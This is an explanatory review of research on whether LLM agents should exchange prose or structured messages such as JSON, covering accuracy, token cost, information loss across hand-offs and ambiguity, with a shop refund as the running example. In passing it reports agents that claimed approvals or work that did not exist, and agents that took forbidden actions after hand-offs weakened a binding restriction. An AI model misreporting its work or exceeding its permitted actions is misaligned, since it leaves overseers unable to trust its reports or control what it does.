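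One cause was the order of the fields. On the letter puzzle, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode, a setting that produces JSON without enforcing a particular schema, always put `answer` before `reason`. A language model writes from beginning to end, so it had to give the answer before writing out any reasoning.

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt replied on behalf of .txt that the comparison was unfair because the prompts for prose and JSON were different. One of the JSON prompts told the model to use "the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing any fields. Tam and colleagues had also used a second model to extract the answers from the prose replies. Kurt rescored one set of these replies and got 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% with the second model and 61% with a more flexible pattern. A large part of a score could therefore depend on how the testers extracted the answers.

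With better prompts, Llama-3-8B scored slightly higher with structured output on all three tasks, such as 77% against 73% on the letter puzzle. That puzzle had 150 questions, so the difference is about six answers. The company .txt has a commercial interest in the result, but Castillo, who had none to declare, reproduced it for the same model. When Castillo ran the tasks on GPT-4o-mini, the two formats scored about the same on maths and the letter puzzle, but on the swapping puzzle prose scored 95% and constrained JSON 90%. With three worked examples in the prompt, the scores were 93% and 66%. The original experiment was flawed, but at least one widely used model did lose accuracy with structured output, even with reasonable prompts.

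To find out where the loss comes from, Lee and colleagues tested ten models on maths, science, logic and writing tasks in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, with and without masking. Across the six open-weight models, average accuracy on the reasoning tasks was 61.5% in free prose, 57.3% when the prompt specified a format, and 55.7% when masking enforced it. Most of the loss therefore came from prompting for a format rather than from masking. Structured answers tended to be shorter, and correct answers became wrong most often where the length changed most.

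Asking for a format in the prompt lowered the scores of three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, by almost nothing, and often raised them on the logic puzzles. But with masking for XML, GPT-5.4 nano's maths score fell by 59 points, because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". With masking for JSON, it did as well as before. Lee and colleagues suspect that its maker had trained it for structured output only in JSON.

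In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues confirmed that the decoder rarely causes a loss of accuracy. When they kept the prompt and the expected format the same, masking matched or improved accuracy for the models they tested. The most consistent gains came from restricting the answer itself. On the letter puzzle with four names, Llama3-8B scored 54% with free reasoning followed by a JSON answer, and enforcing the JSON format did not change the score. Limiting the answer to exactly four letters raised it to 71%. In one case, the model's reasoning correctly listed a, a, d and y but its answer was "aaday", which the limit changed to "aady". Such a limit can correct copying errors if the designer knows what bounds to set.

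But reasoning inside JSON still lowered accuracy. Qwen3-1.7B solved 63% of the maths problems when it wrote its reasoning into a JSON field and 76% when it reasoned in prose first. The larger Qwen3.5-9B solved 92% with its reasoning in JSON and 94% with prose first.

For a message as simple as the refund, a recent model that writes JSON probably loses little or nothing. The evidence for a real loss comes mainly from small open-weight models, which some companies use because they are cheap or run on their own machines. Those companies have good reason to test their format before relying on it. The closed models in the study by Lee and colleagues were also small models from 2025, and none of these experiments included the strongest current models.

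### Prose first, fields afterwards

The usual remedy is to let the model reason in prose and fill in the fields afterwards. A developer can put a `reason` field before the `answer` field in the schema, which prevents GPT-3.5 Turbo's mistake of answering before reasoning but keeps the reasoning inside JSON. A second model call can instead convert a finished prose answer into the format. The model can also reason in a hidden scratchpad, often called thinking mode, before it writes the visible reply.

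Lee and colleagues compared the last two on the open-weight models. A second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and made it worse in 2. Thinking mode improved 43 and worsened 11. The second call was safer, but it roughly doubled the number of tokens. The converting model may also copy the answer incorrectly, as Tam and colleagues occasionally saw with Llama-3-8B.

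Nguyen and colleagues tested a method they call InWriting, which needs less computation than a second call. The model reasons freely until it produces a particular token, such as the one that normally ends a reply. The software then switches on constrained decoding for a short JSON answer. InWriting added fewer than 15 tokens and did as well as the second call or better in most of their tests.

In the shop, the policy agent could first reason in prose about whether the customer is owed money, then fill in the strict refund message. The software would send only the fields and keep the reasoning in a log. If it also sent the reasoning, the message would again contain a free-text field, with the same risks.

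### Message formats in teams of agents

These experiments tested single models that answer questions. *MAS-PromptBench* (Bai and Shi, 2026) varied the format of messages between agents. Free-form messages were ordinary prose, semi-structured ones had labelled slots, such as status, evidence and confidence, filled in with prose, and structured ones put the same information into JSON. Bai and Shi describe the values in the JSON version as more constrained, but the summary, the next step and the evidence in their example are still sentences, so the example resembles the refund message with a `note` field more than the one with only closed types.

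All agents ran on Qwen3.5-9B with thinking mode off. They answered questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and wrote programs for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems. Bai and Shi arranged the teams in four ways: the agents worked independently and voted, passed work down a chain, reported to a coordinator, or all exchanged messages.

The experiment was mainly about prompt tuning, in which a program rewrites the agents' standing instructions and keeps versions that do better on practice questions. Bai and Shi used two such programs, GEPA and MIPRO. The average scores, in per cent, were:

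| | Free-form | Semi-structured | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 21.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| After GEPA | 22.8 | 21.0 | 22.1 |
| After MIPRO | 21.3 | 23.4 | 24.1 |

Structured teams gained most from both programs, 4.3 points from GEPA and 6.3 from MIPRO, and free-form teams gained least. Bai and Shi conclude that an explicit shared structure makes agents' interactions easier to improve. But the structured teams started lowest and had more room to improve. Free-form teams still scored slightly higher after GEPA.

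The structured lead after MIPRO depends on a single result. On HotpotQA, the structured teams in which all agents exchanged messages rose from 28% to 48%, and no other combination gained nearly as much. Without that arrangement on HotpotQA, the averages after MIPRO would be 19.6 for free-form, 21.4 for semi-structured and 20.7 for structured messages.

The tests were probably small, too. Bai and Shi don't give the number of test questions, but the HotpotQA scores move in steps of one point and the LiveCodeBench scores in steps of two, which suggests about 100 and 50 questions. A score of 25% on 100 questions has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus eight points. Averaging eight such scores reduces the uncertainty, but probably not enough to distinguish 21.1 from 17.9.

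The independent teams give another reason for caution, because their scores differed by format even though their agents never send each other messages. Before tuning, they scored 28% on HotpotQA in the free-form setting, 20% in the semi-structured and 22% in the structured. Either chance produced these gaps, or the format instructions changed how each agent worked by itself. The second explanation would fit the loss that Lee and colleagues found, since the agents here ran on a small open-weight model without thinking mode. Either way, the averages can't show which format communicates better. They do suggest that a team's prompts should be revised when it switches from prose to JSON.

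### What the tokens cost

Developers usually pay for commercial models by the token, and structure adds tokens. Without line breaks, the refund message with only closed types has about 140 characters, while the two-sentence prose version has about 100. Field names, quotation marks and braces account for the difference. But the prose version is less specific, and a follow-up question about which charge to reverse would quickly use up the saving.

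Several designers have replaced JSON with more compact notations. *Notation Matters* (2026) tested two of them, TOON and TRON, in agents that call tools. Accuracy fell by 1 to 9 percentage points with TOON, depending on the model. With TRON, the change ranged from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 14. Training data contains a great deal of JSON and very little TOON or TRON, which may explain the losses.

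The model also has to learn an unfamiliar notation from its prompt, which takes extra tokens. *tok* (2026) introduces a compact notation for diagrams of business processes. In one set-up, Claude Sonnet 5.5 used 6,400 to 10,100 more tokens with tok than with the usual XML, because it first had to read tok's reference guide. All of its tok diagrams were valid, compared with 83% and 93% of the XML ones on two sets of tasks. But with shorter instructions that included fixing every warning, all the XML diagrams were valid too, and the model used 7,200 to 12,900 fewer tokens.

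Structure can also save tokens when it replaces long prose. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes CodeAgents, a system that rewrites agents' instructions and plans as lists of roles and short pseudocode with typed variables. CodeAgents used fewer tokens and was more accurate. Instructions and plans tend to be wordy, so this result may not apply to a two-sentence refund request.

When two companies' agents talk, each company pays for its own model. Janghoon Lee (2026), in *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays*, compared messages with the same content across six vendors and found that, for two pairs of vendors, a shorter notation changed which side had the lower bill. Lee also cites earlier work in which compressed messages raised total use by 8% to 11% over JSON, because parsing failures led to extra model calls. Full dialogues in which the agents first negotiated a notation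 cost about half as much as dialogues in English, mostly because they were shorter, averaging 10.8 turns instead of 17.6.

A message's length also matters after it arrives, because the receiving model may reread it at every later step. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that in coding tasks, the text agents read costs more in total than the text they write. The most expensive run of a task typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest run of the same task. Because runs vary this much, a developer would need many repeated runs to tell whether removing some braces and quotation marks had saved money.

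## Does structure stop errors from spreading?

Structured messages help preserve facts as they pass along a chain of agents, mostly when the agents run on weak models. The structure preserves false facts just as well as true ones. To correct a false fact, an agent needs something to check it against, which a format alone doesn't provide.

In the example of the customer with the cancelled card, if the intake agent leaves the cancellation out of its summary, the team loses a fact. If the intake agent writes 7713 for 7731 and the policy agent copies the number, the team passes on a false fact. If the policy agent looks up order 7713, finds no duplicate charge and goes back to the email for the correct number, it corrects the error. A format can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, and most experiments test only one or two.

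### Losses that compound

In the simplest model of loss, every hop keeps the same share of the facts, p, so the share left after n hops is pⁿ. If p is 0.98, about 89% of the facts are left after six hops and about 67% after twenty. A loss too small to notice in one hop can therefore matter in a long chain.

Real chains don't meet most of the model's assumptions. The value of p changes from hop to hop, because turning an email into a form is harder than copying the form. Some facts are also easier to lose than others, and an agent will probably drop the cancelled card sooner than the order number. The model assumes a single line of agents, while many teams split into branches that later merge. It also leaves out false facts and agents that recover a missing fact by rereading the email.

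### Twelve facts over six hops

In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) measured how message format affects these losses. A program generated short work briefs, each with twelve invented facts, such as the owner of a ticket, a deadline, a budget or a ban on some step. The first agent rewrote the brief as a complete hand-off. Each later agent saw only the previous message and had to reissue the whole hand-off in the same format, for six hops in all. After every hop, a strong model read the message and answered twelve questions about it, and code compared its answers with the original facts. Recall is the share of correct answers.

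The agents used one of five formats:

- free prose
- prose with an instruction to convey every fact and copy names, numbers and codes exactly
- JSON with six fixed keys, such as people, quantities and prohibitions
- triples, which are lines that each give a subject, a relation and an object
- key-value lines, with a separate name for each fact

With a strong model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, every format had a recall of at least 97.3% after six hops. Most of the loss came when the first agent converted the brief. Key-value lines, for example, lost 2.7 points at the first hop and almost nothing afterwards. Only free prose kept declining after that, by just 0.4 points between the first hop and the last. Prose with the one-sentence copying instruction reached 100% recall using 143 tokens per message, while JSON reached 99.8% using 194.

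Agents usually do some work of their own before passing a message on. In a second run, Zeng had each agent first analyse which part of the hand-off was most urgent. The agents wrote 24% to 53% more text, but any effect on recall was smaller than two points.

With Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from 2024, recall after six hops ranged from 82% for prose with the copying instruction to 61% for triples. The standard deviation between formats was 8.7 times as large as with the strong model. Zeng also counted how many facts still appeared in their original wording, which doesn't require a model as a judge. The last column below is calculated from the other two and gives the average share of facts that survived each later hop.

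| Format (small model) | After hop 1 | After hop 6 | Kept at each later hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose with copying instruction | 94.7% | 81.5% | 97.0% |
| Free prose | 87.3% | 70.7% | 95.9% |
| JSON | 84.2% | 80.0% | 99.0% |
| Triples | 83.0% | 64.5% | 95.1% |
| Key-value lines | 72.5% | 59.3% | 96.1% |

These numbers fit a model with two parameters better than they fit pⁿ. A share e survives the first encoding and a share r survives each later hop, so e × rⁿ⁻¹ survives n hops. For JSON this gives 0.842 × 0.99⁵, or 80%, after six hops. If every hop had lost as much as the first, only 36% would have survived.

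On the questions, Zeng's main measure, JSON ranked fourth of the five formats after the first hop and second after the sixth. The small model was poor at sorting prose into fixed slots but good at copying the slots once it had filled them. Zeng estimates that JSON would overtake instructed prose around the ninth or tenth hop, but no chain in the experiment was that long.

Triples drifted about as much as free prose, so structure in general doesn't explain the result. Key-value lines started about as low as JSON but then lost three times as much. Zeng suggests that a fixed set of keys gives each fact a stable place, although the reason may be that the model saw far more JSON in training.

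The small model wrote invalid JSON in only 1% of its messages. A validator that checked only the format would have accepted almost all of them, even though about a quarter of the facts were missing or wrong by the last hop.

Changing the model mattered at least as much as changing the format. On the same briefs, the small model's recall after six hops was 18 to 37 points below the strong model's, depending on the format. A company whose agents all run on strong models has little reason to choose JSON to improve recall. But small models often handle intermediate steps, and the choice of format could matter a good deal there. Zeng suggests having a strong model write the JSON once and weaker models relay it, which is plausible but untested.

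### False facts survive too

To see what happens to an error, Zeng ran the small model for three hops and then used code to replace the owner's name with a false one, changing "Felix Okafor" to "Hassan Petrov", for example. The chain then continued for three more hops, once with the false name and once without it. Zeng could do this in 164 of 200 chains, since the name had already disappeared from the others.

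The false name survived to the end in every case with prose and the copying instruction, in 97% of cases with JSON and in 83% with key-value lines. In the unaltered chains, the true names survived 86% to 100% of the time. Key-value lines removed the most errors only because they lost more information overall, whether true or false.

The false name did no detectable damage to the other eleven facts. The data rule out almost any damage for JSON, but they don't rule out a loss of up to 13 points for free prose.

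Zeng points out that no agent could have corrected this error, because nothing else in the brief implied who the owner was. Nothing depended on the name either, so it had little chance to corrupt other facts. A wrong order number is more dangerous, because if the policy agent looks up order 7713, it may retrieve another customer's name, address and payments, which will all be consistent with one another. The experiment therefore shows that copying a message with one false fact doesn't spoil the rest, but not what happens when agents act on that fact.

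### What separate facts leave out

Zeng's agents only had to repeat what they received, while most agents summarise, plan and decide. Zeng cites an experiment by Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages of delegated work. Zeng says the results differ from those of the repetition test because the five stages transformed the content.

The briefs were also complete from the start, so the first agent didn't have to work out what was worth passing on. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested six models from two providers and found a loss at hand-offs for all of them.

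A message may also convey a conclusion without the facts behind it. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) give the example of an agent that knows which connector a customer ordered and another that knows which one the warehouse delivered. There are two equally likely types. If each agent sends only its estimate of the probability that the two connectors match, both will send 50%, whatever they have seen. If they sent the connector names instead, they could tell whether the two match.

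In a larger version of this task, code that combined the agents' probabilities got 44 of 60 cases right, while a model that received the product details got all 60. The agents on the two main models had reported their probabilities exactly, so they hadn't made any mistake. A schema with a field for confidence but none for evidence causes this loss no matter how good the model is.

A message can also keep a fact but understate its importance. Suppose the policy agent finds that a refund needs a manager's approval, which is missing. Another agent summarises this as "approval outstanding, a formality", and the payments agent issues the refund. A test like Zeng's would miss this error, because the summary still shows that the approval is missing.

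Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied this problem in 1,296 simulated office tasks. In each, one agent correctly identified a condition that blocked an action, a second step produced the hand-off, and another agent chose what to do without seeing the original policy. When the hand-off stated the block in full, no agent took a forbidden action. After repeated compression, 97.2% of hand-offs no longer expressed a binding restriction, and 31.9% of tasks ended in a forbidden action. When compression preserved the schema, the restriction weakened in 27.8% of hand-offs, but no agent took a forbidden action.

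The schema had four fields: whether to stop, what condition remained unmet, who could resolve it and what the agent could do in the meantime. Sun and colleagues took 64 hand-offs, most of them damaged, and replayed each one twice. Restoring all four fields reduced the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. The rate was 7.0% when they left out only the stop field, and still zero when they left out any other single field. In a separate test, the stop label alone reduced the rate from 81.2% to zero, but the unmet condition alone reduced it only to 73.4%.

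A field such as `"may_proceed": false` can thus do more to stop the receiving agent than a sentence that mentions the missing approval. But the experiment's design favoured such a field, because Sun and colleagues instructed the agent to obey explicit blocks and not to treat mere caveats as binding. They also set up conditions likely to weaken the hand-offs, so the percentages don't show how often hand-offs weaken in ordinary use.

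### Why constraints vanish where branches merge

The agents in Zeng's experiment formed a single line. *AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) tested other arrangements with 900 tasks from software engineering, IT operations and data engineering. Each team had two to six agents and ran on one of four models.

In the tests of lost information, the first agent received a tracer, a made-up identifier such as `DATASOURCE_CRM_API_V5` that stood for a requirement or data source. The score measures how far the identifier travelled through the team, and 100% means it reached the last layer of agents. In the tests of false beliefs, one agent received a false statement, and a judge model counted the replies that treated it as true.

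| Model | Tracer, all teams | Tracer, chains | Tracer, merging branches | Replies that accepted the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 94.0% | 97.4% | 81.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | about 85% | 83.9% | 64.4% | about 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.3% | 75.9% | 49.4% | 17.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6% | 48.3% | 20.7% | 40.3% |

Keeping true information and resisting false information are partly separate abilities. Qwen preserved tracers much better than GPT-4.1 mini, but it was no better at resisting false claims. The first three models' results on false claims are too close to rank. In a separate test on Llama, replies accepted the least plausible false statements 40% of the time but the most plausible ones 81%.

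The team's arrangement explained between 7% (Qwen) and 40% (Llama) of the variance in each model's tracer scores across tasks. Tracers survived best when every agent could message every other, because the information didn't have to pass through intermediaries. For false claims, the arrangement made a statistically clear difference only with Llama.

Teams with merging branches did worst with all four models. Mazumder and colleagues also counted the hops where the sender's message contained the tracer but the receiver's output didn't. GPT-4.1 mini lost the tracer in 16% of hops in chains and 33% in merging teams, while Qwen lost it in 3% in chains and 16% in merging teams. The same model therefore has a different p in different parts of a system, which the simple compounding model can't represent.

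The likely reason is that an agent in a chain receives one message and can pass most of it on, while an agent that merges branches receives several and must choose what to keep in a single reply. If a requirement appears in only one of those messages, the agent can leave it out and still write a reply that looks complete.

In one task, an agent received two reports, one of which said that software images had to come from an approved private registry and labelled this a critical security constraint. The agent wrote a full deployment plan with update rules and resource limits but left out the registry rule. In another task, one of three inputs required keeping raw data for 97 days and masking personal details. The final plan covered data collection and hosting but left out both requirements.

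Mazumder and colleagues classified all 90 cases in which a merging team failed to carry the tracer to the end. In 47, the merging agent received the tracer but left it out. In 22, the tracer disappeared before reaching the merging agent, usually because the first agent never mentioned it. In the other 21, the merging agent passed it on and a later agent dropped it.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Each task had its own arrangement, so the teams with merging branches also had different tasks from the chains. The score requires the exact identifier, so an agent could lose points for restating a rule in its own words, although in the two cases above the rule itself was missing. Because the experiment didn't vary the message format, it can't show whether JSON would have helped.

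Structured messages do let ordinary code preserve requirements that a merging agent leaves out. If every branch lists its requirements in a `constraints` field, code can join the lists and attach the result to the merging agent's output. In the shop, a report on the customer's email might contain "card cancelled" while reports on the order and the delivery don't mention it. Code would pass the warning on even if the merging agent omitted it. The payments agent could still ignore the warning, and code couldn't resolve a conflict between two branches that named different cards. Mazumder and colleagues propose a simpler version, in which the merging agent has to restate the constraints, but they haven't tested it.

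### What lets an agent correct an error

A message can include extra information that makes errors detectable. If the refund request gives only an amount of €48.50, code can't detect a wrong digit from the message alone. If it also gives two charges and a total of €97.00, code can compare the numbers and detect an error in any one of them. The check can't show which number is wrong, and it fails if the sender calculated the total from the wrong amount.

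An explanation might serve the same purpose for a model, since a reader who can follow the steps may notice a mistake. Chun and Ahmed (2026), in *What Do Agents Communicate?*, tested this by removing parts of messages. They used teams of three agents on 4,133 questions in maths, general knowledge and code, with two Qwen2.5 models of 32 billion parameters. Another model labelled each part of a message as an answer, reasoning, verification, a reference to another agent or a statement that nothing had changed. They then used software to mask one category at a time and ran the teams again.

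The effects varied widely. Without the reasoning, one model's maths score fell by 18.6 points in a chain of agents with assigned roles but rose by 18.1 in a chain without roles. Averaged over all five team designs, that model's maths score fell by 1.1 points. The average changes for general knowledge and code ranged from a fall of 1.7 points to a gain of 1.0.

Removing verification lowered one maths score by 18.1 points but raised the average on general knowledge by nearly five points for both models. On code, the average rose by 5.8 points for one model and fell by 3.9 for the other. Chun and Ahmed conclude that missing reasoning and verification significantly degrade performance, which is a stronger claim than these averages support.

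Some of the largest effects are also hard to believe. In one team, removing references to other agents lowered the score by 31 points, although only 0.09% of messages contained one. In another, a score of 34.9% reportedly rose by 70.4, which would take it above 100% if the increase is in percentage points. The individual results therefore deserve little weight.

Chun and Ahmed then tried to repair failures with a method called CARA. It requires every agent to include reasoning and verification, and every agent after the first to refer to an earlier message. If something is missing, the agent has to revise its reply, up to three times. For questions that a team answered correctly without masking but incorrectly with it, CARA restored an average of 48% to 71% of the correct answers, depending on the model and subject, and 86% in the best case. For questions that the team got wrong with and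 without masking, it corrected an average of only 4% to 30%.

The lower range is the better measure of correction, because the team could already answer the other questions. Even so, a plain second attempt might have produced some of those corrections, and Chun and Ahmed don't report that comparison. They also applied CARA only to failures, so the results don't show how many correct answers it would have made wrong. The method checks that a message contains verification but doesn't check that the verification is right.

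The three-part messages in *MASBench*, which code checks for unsupported claims, come closer to checking content. Agents send them in a game where they collect wood, sand and stone and deliver them to warehouses. When agents chose whether to send a message and to whom, this format raised scores by 1.1 to 2.3 points out of 100, depending on the model. It also reduced the tokens in messages by 20% to 46%.

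*MASBench* didn't test the rejection rules separately, so those gains can only be attributed to the format as a whole. The choice of recipient made a bigger difference. Agents that decided whether and whom to message scored 2.4 to 6.6 points higher than agents that wrote to a random teammate.

Evidence can also go out of date after a message passes the check. In one game, a teammate told an agent carrying four units of sand that a warehouse had room for it. When the agent arrived, its own display showed no room for sand. The agent assumed the display was delayed, trusted "the team's verified report" and tried to unload, which failed. Timestamping each claim and giving priority to newer observations might have prevented this.

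An agent can sometimes avoid an error by asking its partner for missing evidence. *MASBench* also has questions for which two agents each hold half of the evidence. In one, an agent had to compare the awards of two people. It found none for the second person in its own documents and immediately gave the wrong answer. In the structured version, it first asked its partner, who knew of four awards, and then answered correctly. Across five models, the structured version raised scores by 0.8 to 7.4 points. Its instructions require a question in the first message and forbid a final answer there, so the requirement to ask may have helped more than the message format.

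Chu and Shen measured the benefit of a question more directly. One agent knew an error code, and another held a manual with 16 or 64 entries. Messages were limited to 64 tokens. When the second agent sent as much of the manual as would fit, the agents answered 74 out of 100 cases correctly. When the first agent sent the code before the other replied, they answered all 100 correctly. This advantage disappeared when the notation was compact enough to fit the whole manual into one message. The benefit of asking also depends on the model. Gemma-4-E4B left the code out of its question in 32 of 50 exchanges and did slightly worse than with no question.

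The largest gains in *MASBench* came from requiring the agents who held the facts to check each proposal. Five agents with private calendars looked for a common meeting time. When the agents had memory of earlier rounds but discussed freely, the four models found a valid time in 2% to 40% of cases. When the agents proposed times in JSON and then voted 1 or 0 on a numbered list, success rates rose to between 42% and 63.5%. If a time clashed with somebody's calendar, the one agent who could see the clash could vote against it. Much of the improvement probably came from the voting itself, though the JSON made the votes easy to count.

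An agent can also check the original record instead of relying on the message. When Sun and colleagues left the hand-offs damaged but gave the receiving agent a simulated permission lookup, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. In the shop, the payments step could look up the manager's approval itself. But the hand-off would still be wrong, and any later agent that relied on it without a lookup could repeat the mistake.

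## Which format leaves less room for misunderstanding?

Fields remove the ambiguities that their designer thought of, such as which charge to refund and in what currency. But two agents can still read the same value differently, and a sender can't express a condition that has no field. Conversation can solve both problems if one of the agents notices that something is unclear and asks, but agents often don't.

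### Four ambiguities in a refund request

A prose request to refund the duplicate charge can be ambiguous in at least four ways:

| Ambiguity | Wording | Possible readings | Field that settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | "Refund one of them" | The first charge or the second | `"charge_number": 2` |
| Scope | "Unless that has already happened" | A refund of this charge, or any refund on the order | `"skip_if_refunded_charge": 2` |
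| Unit | "Refund 48.50" | Euros, dollars or another currency | `"currency": "EUR"` |
| Type of act | "You can refund the second charge" | A request, a permission, or a report that a refund is possible | `"type": "request"` |

The scope field in the table is new. The strictest of the four refund messages had `"skip_if_refunded": true`, which is as ambiguous as the prose. If the shop gave the customer €5 back last week because the parcel was late, a payments agent that applies the field to the whole order would skip the refund. Field names are short pieces of natural language and can be as vague as a sentence. Even the new field doesn't specify whether a partial refund counts.

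Identifiers work only if both agents use the same ones. If the shop numbers charges in the order they were paid and the payments company numbers them in the order the bank settled them, "charge 2" may mean a different payment to each. Using the payments company's unique identifier for the charge would prevent this.

A structured message can also omit a unit that prose would have included. People usually write a price with its currency, but the MCP refund tool described earlier has an `amount_cents` field and no currency field. The amount becomes ambiguous if the shop starts selling in dollars as well as its current currency.

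Missing details and unclear references made up more than half of the hand-off errors in *AgentAsk* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which audited 824 logs from agent teams. Missing details, such as a unit or a condition, accounted for 29.1% of the errors, and names or pronouns that no longer pointed to the same thing accounted for 27.3%. Another 36.8% were wrong or malformed content, and in 6.8% the task went to an agent with the wrong skills. Required fields and identifiers could probably prevent many of the missing details and unclear references, but few of the wrong values.

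### Same schema, different readings

A message can pass validation even if the sender and receiver interpret its fields differently. Suppose the refund schema has a field `priority` with the values `low`, `normal` and `high`. The policy agent picks `high` because the customer should have her money today, but the payments agent takes `high` to mean ahead of other refunds, which could be next week if there is a backlog. Similarly, `"approved": true` might mean that the shop's policy allows the refund or that a manager has signed off on it.

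The designer can explain the values in the schema's description, but it is safer to replace them with facts that someone can check, such as a `pay_by` date and the ID of the manager's approval.

A contract negotiation described in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) shows why the identifier helps. The paper covers more than 2,500 runs in which agents using recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, acted for different people or companies and kept their files private. In the negotiation, an agent reported "Approved and filed", but its team's lead agent found no approval record in the expected place. The first agent may have meant something weaker by "approved", or it may have been wrong. In either case, a required approval identifier would have given software something to look up.

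A missing field causes a different problem. Suppose the shop refunds a shirt only after the customer has sent it back. The policy agent could state this condition in half a sentence of prose, but the schema has no field for it. If the policy agent leaves the condition out, the payments agent pays at once. The policy agent might instead choose `not_delivered` as the reason, because the customer no longer has the shirt, and the shop might then blame the courier for losing it. The policy agent could also wait to send the request until the shirt arrives, if the system allows that.

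Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents often dropped, narrowed or broadened conditions, including price ceilings and approval requirements, when they delegated work. The agents could include plain text in their messages, so a lack of suitable fields can't explain all of these changes.

A schema has one clear advantage here because it lets code detect when a required field is empty. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) damaged messages in agent teams and traced the effects. When they removed part of a message but left it readable to software, 76.2% of the resulting failures gave no immediate warning. In one run, the model assigned to verify a message accepted it even though three required pieces of evidence were missing. A simple check in code would have rejected it. The final answer was still correct, and the run counted as a failure only because the evidence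 was missing.

### Meanings that nobody could check

FIPA tried to standardize the meaning of messages as well as their format. Every agent had to support only one message type, `not-understood`, so it had a standard way to report that it didn't understand a message. The other types were optional, but an agent that used one had to follow its formal definition.

But those definitions referred to agents' beliefs, which outsiders couldn't check. In 1998 the computer scientist Munindar Singh argued that they therefore couldn't work for agents from different designers. Most programs don't contain a list of beliefs, and two programs with identical lists may still behave differently. Whether a program complied with the definitions would then depend only on how its designer described it.

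Singh also objected that the rules were too strict. In the language on which FIPA based its draft standard, an agent could inform another of something only if it believed that the other didn't already believe it. After a negotiation, an agent therefore couldn't confirm the result with "Okay, so the price is $5," which is one of the simplest ways to catch a misunderstanding. The message types were also limited to informing and asking, with no separate types for promising, permitting or forbidding.

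Singh's alternative was to define messages by the public commitments they create. At an auction, a winning bidder owes the price even if they never intended to pay. Likewise, an agent that quotes a price could commit its owner to sell at that price if the buyer accepts within a set time. An observer can use the messages and what happens next to check whether the owner kept the commitment, without knowing how either agent works. In the shop, `approved` could mean that the shop bears the loss if the refund turns out to be wrong. The two agents might still disagree about a case, but the dispute would be over a published rule.

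The older approach works in some settings. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011) defines messages through mental states for AgentSpeak, a programming language in which agents have explicit beliefs. It argues that this avoids Singh's objections within such a language, but accepts that commitments may suit general-purpose languages better. Language models don't have a list of beliefs that another company could inspect, so Singh's objection applies to today's agents too.

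Twenty years after his criticism, Singh (2018) added in *Service-Oriented Computing* that a fixed set of message types rarely suits every application. Developers add their own undocumented meanings to the standard types. He recommends specific types for each application, again defined through commitments. A `refund_request` with published consequences would therefore be better than a general `request`.

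### The argument against human language

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, argue that prose is the wrong medium for agents altogether. A language model represents its current situation as a long list of numbers, its internal state. Call agent A's state h. To communicate, A turns h into a text, f(h), and agent B reconstructs a state ĥ from that text. Many different states can produce the same text, so B can't recover exactly the state that A had. The paper adds up the expected squared differences over all T exchanges:

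L = Σₜ E‖hₜ − ĥₜ‖²

It argues that L can't fall to zero while agents use ordinary language, and that the accumulated loss makes the agents diverge and act inconsistently.

Agents can understand each other even though a short text can't preserve every detail of an internal state. The payments agent needs to know the order, the charge, the amount and the condition, not the rest of the policy agent's state. L measures the distance between states, not whether a difference affects the refund. In Zeng's relay experiment, a strong model preserved almost every fact over six hops in prose.

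Zhou, Feng and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They cite studies of agent teams that lost track of their goals or reported work they hadn't done. These studies show that agents fail while using prose, but not that prose caused the failures or that another medium would have prevented them.

The paper doesn't support JSON over prose, because JSON is also text and the paper states that function calling has the same problem as prose. It proposes instead that agents directly exchange arrays of numbers that represent their states, which would require models with compatible internal representations. It also acknowledges that prose is easier for people to read and debug.

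### What conversation can repair

People often resolve misunderstandings by talking, and linguists call the process of making sure they understand each other well enough for their purpose grounding. Besides asking which charge to reverse, a payments agent could paraphrase the request: "I'll send €48.50 back to the card ending in 4417, all right?" The policy agent could then reply that the bank has cancelled that card, even though no schema had a field for that information.

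Some of the successful agents in the study by Shekkizhar and colleagues similarly repeated the terms before filing a contract, so that both sides' copies would match. The protocol didn't require this, and other pairs filed records that disagreed. Sometimes a fact came up in conversation, but neither agent entered it in the corresponding field of its record.

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) measured how much conversation helps two agents coordinate. Each agent bought resources such as wood and stone from a shared supply for projects the other couldn't see. If their combined orders exceeded the supply, neither earned anything. The agents could send up to five messages each before submitting their orders as JSON. Conversation raised their joint score from 18.0% to 63.2% of the best possible result when their goals conflicted strongly, and from 56.8% to 87.2%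 when their goals were fully compatible.

The game needs at least three messages before the agents can work out the best joint plan, so one completed form from each side wouldn't be enough. But the experiment compared conversation only with silence, so it doesn't show that prose works better than structured messages with room for questions. The agents that talked still ordered too much in 15.7% of rounds. Some lost track of what a term referred to or what they had agreed, although each model could solve the game alone when it had all the information.

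Longer conversations can also introduce errors. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,211 failed discussions and found that some agents agreed too early or abandoned a correct minority answer. Many errors appeared only after the agents had read each other's replies. Since the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often discussion helps.

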